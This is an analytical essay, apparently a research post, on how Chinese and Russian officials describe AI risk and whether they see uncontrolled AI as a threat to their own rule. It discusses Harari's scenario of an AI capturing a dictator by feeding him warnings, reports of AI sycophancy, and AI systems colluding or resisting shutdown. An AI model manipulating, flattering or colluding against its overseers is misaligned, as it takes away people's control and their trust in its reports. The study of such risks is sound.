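Putin told Tucker Carlson in 2024 that nobody could stop AI research, and repeated at Valdai in October 2026 that nobody could stop technical progress. This argument is weaker than he made it sound, because a government that blocks many foreign websites can evidently block some technologies when it wants to. Russia's interests provide a stronger argument against heavy rules, since the country is behind in AI and such rules would first burden the domestic developers he wants to help.

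Human control over agents is harder to reconcile with the plan to put them everywhere. If agents replace middle-level staff, they remove many of the people who would have noticed when something was going wrong. Putin said that almost everyone would have to learn to work with autonomous systems. Perhaps he expects the people trained this way to supervise the agents, but he did not say how many agents one person could reasonably watch.

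### What was new

Putin had warned about dependence before November 2026, but by then he had become more specific. In 2023 he objected to a foreign monopoly and in 2025 to "critical dependence", without explaining in much detail what foreigners might do. The button and the covert use are two things they might do, and they require different defences.

Putin's concern about foreign values in AI changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he complained about what Western models leave out, which he saw as a danger to Russian culture. By 2026 he was concerned with what the models put in and how it affects the minds of the people who use them. The later claim is larger, because people whose views shift "imperceptibly" wouldn't know that there was anything to correct, whereas a Russian who gets a poor answer about Pushkin can look elsewhere.

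Putin's call for human control over AI agents was the newest element of his 2026 speech. His 2024 answer to Carlson was about research in general and left rules for later, whereas the 2026 demand applies to products already in use. Reports of the speech do not mention an international agreement on uncontrolled AI or the comparison with nuclear weapons, both of which were part of the 2024 answer. Russia was pursuing an initiative at the United Nations at the time, but a Sputnik headline from the day before the speech presented it as a challenge to the West's grip on AI.

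The reports also do not describe him warning of a threat to human survival. But RBC reported on the same evening that Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church and a close ally of Putin, saw the development of AI as a sign that the apocalypse was approaching.

### A danger to the presidency?

None of these statements presents AI as a danger to the presidency or to Putin's own power. For the November 2026 speech, this conclusion relies on news reports, which are selective. But a warning that AI might threaten the president would have been major news, and Kommersant, RBC and the foreign agencies are unlikely to have all left it out.

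A few of Putin's remarks come close to addressing political security. In November he demanded protection for "the state", infrastructure and citizens, in that order. In Russia "the state" can easily include the people who run it, but he was talking about cyberattacks, and any president might ask for government networks to be protected first. If he had wanted to raise the political order, he could have used the phrase "constitutional order" from Russian doctrine.

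The passage on values is easier to read politically. If Putin thinks foreign models are shaping the minds of millions, he could reasonably worry about how those people will vote or whether they will protest. Officials who remember the demonstrations of 2011 and 2012 will easily see the connection. Putin did not state this connection and spoke of sovereignty over thoughts and values. Even on the most political reading, the threat would come from foreigners who train persuasive models, and those models could persuade people while remaining fully under their developers' control.

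"Digital totalitarianism", by contrast, is a danger to the ruled from their rulers or from whoever tunes the algorithms. The 2023 deepfake did concern Putin personally, and a convincing false order in his voice could be serious in a country where so much depends on one man. But a student made that deepfake, using a tool that worked as intended.

Putin shows little concern about the risk AI poses to himself, perhaps partly because, according to Peskov, he does not use it in his work. A leader who works from paper folders might feel out of reach of an agent that misbehaves. But the folders give him little protection, because other people write what is in them. Putin has forecast that agents will soon replace middle-level staff, and much of what reaches a president's desk starts with staff at that level.

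## Do these states describe uncontrolled AI as a threat to their rulers?

As far as the public record shows, neither Xi nor Putin has described AI that escapes human control as a threat to his own power, and their ministries haven't either. Yet there is a simple argument for expecting such a description:

1. Rulers such as Xi and Putin put their own survival in power first.
2. An AI that nobody controls could take that power from them.
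3. Their officials think that such an AI is plausible.
4. Officials who see a threat to the ruler will say so in public.

If all four premises hold, someone in Beijing or Moscow should have issued the warning by now. That no one has is less surprising than it seems, because the argument needs every premise. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 percent. It matters which premise is false, because a ruler who doesn't believe in the danger will behave quite differently from one who believes in it and keeps quiet.

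It is fairly safe to assume that rulers put survival first. China's definition of political security practically states this, and Putin backed the constitutional amendments that let him run again. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint "Declaration toward Peace" in Shenzhen that included language protecting themselves. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, quotes a passage that calls respect for the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance". The declaration also warns the International Criminal Court, which issued a warrant for Putin's arrest in 2023, not to abuse its jurisdiction.

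However, a ruler who cares most about staying in power may still see other threats as greater than AI. If Xi or Putin thinks falling behind the United States is the greater danger to his rule, he will want the technology quickly and have little reason to publicize its risks.

### Harari's argument about dictators

In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the best-known argument that AI could take power from a dictator. In a passage reposted by Newwz Space, he says dictators are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defences against AI. He argues that an AI could seize power more easily by ingratiating itself with "some paranoid Tiberius" than by breaking out of a laboratory.

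The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of what he heard. In Harari's modern version, a security algorithm wakes a dictator to warn him that the defence minister plans to kill him in the morning, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator ignores the warning and it is accurate, he dies, but if he always believes such warnings, the algorithm decides who survives in his government. He can't easily check the warning because he relies on the same algorithm to watch everyone else.

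The argument depends on an AI needing to win over fewer people in a dictatorship than in a democracy. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI which had learned to manipulate an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. A dictator has usually brought such institutions under control already. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* takes a related point from the book, that a surveillance system strong enough to make resistance impossible could also act against the autocrat who ordered it.

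Paranoid rulers distrust machines as well as ministers, and many keep rival security agencies that spy on one another. A dictator could ask a second agency about the defence minister, but this works only if the agencies have independent information. If they all use the same AI model, they may all give the dictator the same wrong answer.

A dictator who does become suspicious can also act faster than a democratic leader, since no court will delay an order to shut a system down. Harari's example partly supports this objection, because Tiberius still had enough power to order the execution of Sejanus in AD 31. But a system that ran the paperwork of twenty ministries would be much harder to remove than one man whom soldiers could arrest.

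The contrast with democracy may also be too sharp. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, and an AI might find it easier to persuade millions of voters than one suspicious autocrat. NBR's *Democrats vs dictators*, a review of Harari's book, argues more generally that he may overstate how unprecedented the change is. Courtiers have long controlled what rulers hear, so rulers have some practice in dealing with them.

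These objections make capture less likely but don't rule it out. A captured ruler would stay in office, so guards and informers watching for a coup would see nothing unusual. The ruler would think the system was exceptionally loyal, so any warning would have to come before the capture.

### What officials seem to believe

Much of the evidence on whether people in China take such systems seriously is about companies. According to jacquesthibs, these companies don't seem to expect superintelligence. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted that neither the government nor the laboratories were convinced even about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. These are outsiders' impressions, and executives with products to sell are a poor guide to what security officials fear.

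Some official and military authors have clearly considered the possibility. In 2019, specialists at the Academy of Military Science, the army's main research institute, listed the risks of military AI. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) reports that these included a superintelligence that could evolve by itself and might end in machines "controlling society or even enslaving humanity". The list came five years before China's first AI safety framework. The latest framework and the *Qiushi* essay have since brought similar ideas to many more readers.

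The Ministry of State Security's case of the AI that built an "underground forum" supports the same conclusion. China News Service (中新网) tagged its report with keywords including "banding together" (抱团) and "cross-border" (跨境), which suggests several systems had cooperated.

Other evidence suggests that Chinese officials aren't very frightened of uncontrolled AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that, from Beijing, it could look simple to stop a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. It adds that warnings of an AI apocalypse feel remote and Western to many people in China.

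This evidence is consistent if officials believe that an agent can disobey its user but doubt that it could defeat the state. The doubt has some basis, since the Chinese government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the riots of 2009, and few other governments could do the same. But a blackout would do little about copies of a system in other countries, and it wouldn't help against a system the ruler wants to keep running, which is the case Harari describes.

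There is less evidence on Russia. Putin compared uncontrolled AI research with nuclear weapons in 2024, and the Russian companies' code of ethics calls for state control of strong AI. Neither suggests that Russian officials expect an AI to overpower the government.

### Eight texts side by side

The table puts the same four questions to six Chinese texts and two Russian ones.

| Text | What is in danger | Who or what causes the harm | Remedy | Main audience |
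|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot measures, July 2023 | State power and the socialist system, among others | Chatbot answers, and the people who provide or use the service | Filters, tests and filing | Chinese AI companies |
| Third Plenum's supervision clause, July 2024 | Public safety, judging by its position | Unspecified | A supervision system | Officials |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | The common security of all countries | "Loss of control", with no details | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Foreign delegates |
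| Chen's article, September 2026 | Political, institutional and ideological security, among others | Mostly hostile forces, spies and rival states | Risk controls and Chinese technology | Internet regulators |
| Safety framework 3.0, September 2026 | The public, national security, human survival | Disobedient models, among many other causes | Tests and safeguards | Chinese companies, foreign experts |
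| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Human survival, among others | AI with unexpected goals, as well as human misuse | Shared tools, flexible rules, cooperation on easy subjects | Party members |
| Russia's AI law, July 2026 | Technological independence, individuals and society | Mainly foreign control | Russian-controlled models | Developers and state customers |
| Putin's AI Journey speech, November 2026 | The state, infrastructure, citizens, Russian values | Foreign suppliers, attackers, unsupervised agents | Domestic models, human control of agents | Developers, officials, foreign guests |

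Chinese authors attribute threats to the political order to people who misuse AI or to a chatbot that gives the wrong answer. When they discuss the dangers of AI that acts on its own, they name the public, all countries or humanity as the victim. The framework comes closest to describing such AI as a threat to the political order, because it mentions national security. Putin named no victim when he discussed AI agents without human control.

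This pattern probably comes partly from the division of labour between offices. The security ministry fights human enemies, the standards committee lists technical failures, and diplomats look for dangers that every country shares. Each would describe AI differently even if nobody had decided to leave the Party out of passages about uncontrolled systems. But Xi oversees all of these offices and could have described uncontrolled AI as a threat to the Party himself.

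### Why officials might say nothing

The weakest premise is probably that officials would announce such a threat. They might not, partly because imagining the Party's overthrow may be taboo. Harari observes that authors in dictatorships are usually wary of criticising their rulers, so mostly authors in democracies write stories about AI takeover, and they set them in their own countries.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) reports a recent example of such caution. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on a personal blog that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few technology companies keep the best systems for themselves. After one sentence on how communism would raise living standards, Liu broke off, worried that the post wouldn't get past the censors. A story about a machine that removes the Communist Party must seem much riskier than a friendly remark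 about communism.

Liu isn't an official, though. A general taboo on discussing the Party's fall can't be the explanation, because Party leaders discuss it fairly often. Xi warned the Politburo in 2012 that worsening corruption would eventually destroy the Party and the state (亡党亡国). Party schools teach cadres about the collapse of the Soviet Union. Chen has said explicitly that enemies who use AI threaten the political system.

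A narrower taboo, against discussing threats the Party is to blame for, might be the explanation. Hostile forces are easy to blame because the Party isn't responsible for them, whereas a Chinese model that seized power might well have passed the Party's own tests. Corruption is also the Party's fault, but it was Xi who raised it, and a junior author may not have the same freedom. Metcalf explains that researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) avoid recommending policy, which is the Party's prerogative. A researcher worried about accountability for autonomous weapons will instead summarise what Western scholars have written about the problem.

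A worry about the Party might leave similar traces. A Chinese author who shared Harari's fear could write about an AI that gains control of an American president and let readers draw the parallel. Several such essays in Party journals would be decent evidence of a hidden concern.

Diplomacy only partly explains why these texts don't describe uncontrolled AI as a threat to the Party. Xi was addressing foreign delegates in Shanghai, so he naturally spoke about the security of all countries. But if officials reserved the danger to the Party for domestic readers, they should mention it in Chinese texts written for other officials. Chen wrote about political security for internet regulators but attributed the threats to human enemies. The *Qiushi* essay discussed runaway AI for Party members but named humanity as the victim.

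Borrowing from the international debate better explains the wording. The idea of an AI that copies itself, resists shutdown and improves itself until nobody can stop it comes mostly from English-language research, where the usual concern is harm to humanity. A Chinese drafter who borrows this idea may also name humanity as the victim, without considering whether to name the Party instead. Metcalf describes a 2021 study of autonomous weapons by scientists at China's National University of Defense Technology that cited only foreign sources. At least one of framework 3.0's examples of disobedient models also seems to be American.

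If borrowing is the main reason, the victim that Chinese agencies describe should change as they begin to write about incidents of their own. The security ministry's "underground forum" piece is the best test so far, and its headline didn't present the Party as the target.

It is also possible that the leaders don't have this worry. Thorbecke takes roughly this view in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, and notes that Chen's article doesn't mention human extinction.

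Leaders' use of AI is better evidence of whether they fear it than what they leave out of their speeches. Cowhig describes China's "AI Plus" programme as a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. Putin wants AI throughout Russian government by 2030. Leaders who seriously feared losing power to their own AI would presumably introduce it elsewhere first. They might still use it in government early if they thought they could manage the risk, or that a permanent American lead was worse.

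The available evidence suggests that borrowing and a lack of worry explain the official silence about a threat to the Party better than secrecy does. Officials seem to have adopted a foreign description of the danger. Most of them trust the state to shut down an uncontrolled system, so they had little reason to ask what one would mean for the Party. They may still have a hidden fear, but the silence alone is not enough evidence of it.

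Some kinds of evidence would help to decide between these explanations:

- Internal reports. If authors in *neibu* channels discussed machines as a threat to the Party's leadership while the open press did not, a taboo would be the best explanation.
- Rules for leaders' own offices. Leaders who feared manipulation would limit the use of AI to summarise their papers, or insist on several independent models and a paper channel that no model touches.
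- The reaction to a serious accident in China. If officials still spoke only of humanity after a Chinese system had disrupted a Chinese ministry, borrowing would no longer be a convincing excuse.
- The response to a signal from Xi. If he linked loss of control to the Party's rule and detailed articles followed within days, their authors had probably had the idea for some time.

### The Party's army

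Chinese officials are most likely to have considered the danger of uncontrolled AI to the Party in the case of the armed forces. The PLA belongs to the Party, not to the Chinese state, and its most important political rule is the Party's "absolute leadership" (绝对领导) over the army. A weapon that chooses its own targets conflicts with this rule because nobody is directing it while it chooses.

Metcalf considers the PLA's overriding problem with military AI to be that the army wants the advantages of autonomous systems while the Party wants complete control of the army. The operator of a fully autonomous weapon must at some point give up control to the software, which Metcalf judges unacceptable under the doctrine of the time. Yet none of the PLA sources on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party.

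A 2020 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, discussed other risks. It warned that soldiers who spend a long time on a virtual battlefield may lose their moral judgement, and that a side without AI weapons may turn to terrorism. It also warned that responsibility for a mistake would be spread across designers, producers, managers and users until nobody was responsible. In 2021 the newspaper printed a debate between two authors, Liang and Hong. Liang expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", and cited the civilians whom American drones had killed.

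Besides superintelligence, the Academy of Military Science specialists had more practical concerns. They asked who should write the rules an unmanned vehicle uses to make choices, and who would be responsible for a mistaken strike on a civilian target. They also feared that commercial AI products would leak data about military personnel.

Several of these concerns could have led to a discussion of the Party. If nobody is responsible for what a weapon does, for example, the Party has nobody to discipline. Metcalf calls the absence of political language conspicuous and suggests that the authors may have left the Party out because its role is implicit. That is plausible, but PLA authors usually make that role explicit. They treat military ethics as a political subject, and a 2017 slogan that appeared in newspapers and on posters across the army begins with "Follow the Party!"

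The finding is limited because Metcalf had only a handful of sources, the PLA had published no official policy on the ethics of military AI, and the review is four years old. It is good evidence that the connection wasn't a standard theme by 2022, but it doesn't rule out that some officers had made it.

More recent military statements address similar subjects. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports a *PLA Daily* article saying that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for the final decision, to ensure accountability. In The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, Jiang Bin, speaking for the Chinese military, responds to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI. He warns that countries could use AI to violate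 others' sovereignty, and that letting algorithms decide life and death could erode accountability in war. He was criticising American conduct and mentioned no danger to the Party.

Chen's article shows why the army would find autonomy hard to avoid. In the text published by 金融界, his item on warfare cites the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped combine intelligence, support decisions and identify targets. A minister who fears losing such a war will want Chinese forces to have more capable systems, and an enemy who reacts in seconds leaves little time for a human commander to decide and even less for a Party committee.

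A *PLA Daily* article on flattery by AI came much closer to Harari's argument. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that the newspaper described models that alter facts to suit their users' biases and even endorse blatant errors, and called this a "severe threat". If the user were a general secretary instead of a field commander, this would be nearly the danger Harari describes, except that the AI would only have to keep agreeing and would need no plan of its own. But the article was about harm to military operations and did not extend the warning to leaders higher up the chain of command.

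Xi's purges may have made that kind of error more likely. An article from the Royal Australian Air Force argues that they have removed many experienced commanders, so the PLA increasingly relies on AI to compensate, while political pressure distorts the data the AI depends on. An officer who is afraid to report bad news to a superior will probably also be afraid to enter it in a database. Xi could then lose an accurate view of his own army even if no system escaped control. The article adds that Chinese military publications consistently leave responsibility and final decisions with human commanders, but this helps only if the commanders can recognise when the system is wrong.

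### Human control in talks with Washington

When Xi met Joe Biden in Peru in November 2024, the two also agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star. The agreement leaves open which people should decide, so a mutinous general who launched a missile would still meet its terms. A Party worried about its own authority would need the stronger principle of absolute leadership, which an American president would be unlikely to endorse.

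By the time Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump's administration had begun to call AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) lists two results of the visit: a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government agreed to slow down. Xi called for joint action against misuse and said that AI must stay under human control. The incident channel would be useful if an AI system did something its own government hadn't ordered, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for an attack.

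The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying both that humans should always take part in any military decision that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second wording is narrower, and under it a drone could still choose a minor target by itself. A person can also be "involved" in a decision by approving whatever the machine proposes.

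Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, which the internet regulator reposted, doesn't mention military decisions. According to it, Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. "Superintelligence" (超级智能) appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, listed after farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. The PLA's news site published the same text, although its readers have the most obvious interest in a promise about weapons.

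The omission leaves Beijing free to deny that it made a specific military promise. It doesn't show that Bessent was wrong, because such summaries are short and Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even in Bessent's stronger version, the understanding protects human involvement in war and doesn't address who governs China.

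Putin was also in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) summarises the three leaders' declaration as covering nuclear risks, United Nations reform and fuel supplies, with no mention of AI. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

### Command in Russia

Russia has no counterpart to the Party's absolute leadership of the army. Its nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. One can infer that a system that launched them without him would take over his power, but the doctrine does not describe this danger. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have accepted that people should be able to intervene and deactivate such weapons, but they want each state to choose its own form of control.

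Soviet leaders dealt with an early version of this problem in the 1980s, when they built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if a first strike had killed the leadership. They kept duty officers in the chain so that a computer wouldn't make the final decision.

If Harari is right, Putin's government should be easier for a machine to capture than a ruling party with many senior members who might object. The difference may be small in practice, since Xi has removed many of the people who could have objected to him. Russia's strategies and Putin's speeches do not suggest that Moscow worries about capture more than Beijing does.

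Chinese officials often describe rumours, corruption and colour revolutions as threats to the Party's rule, so it is notable when they don't describe uncontrolled AI that way. Putin seldom describes any threat as one to himself. In June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries marched towards Moscow in the most serious armed challenge of his presidency, he called it a deadly threat to Russian statehood. If he wouldn't name himself as the target then, he is unlikely to do so over an AI agent, so his silence is weaker evidence than the Party's that uncontrolled AI isn't seen as a threat to those in power.
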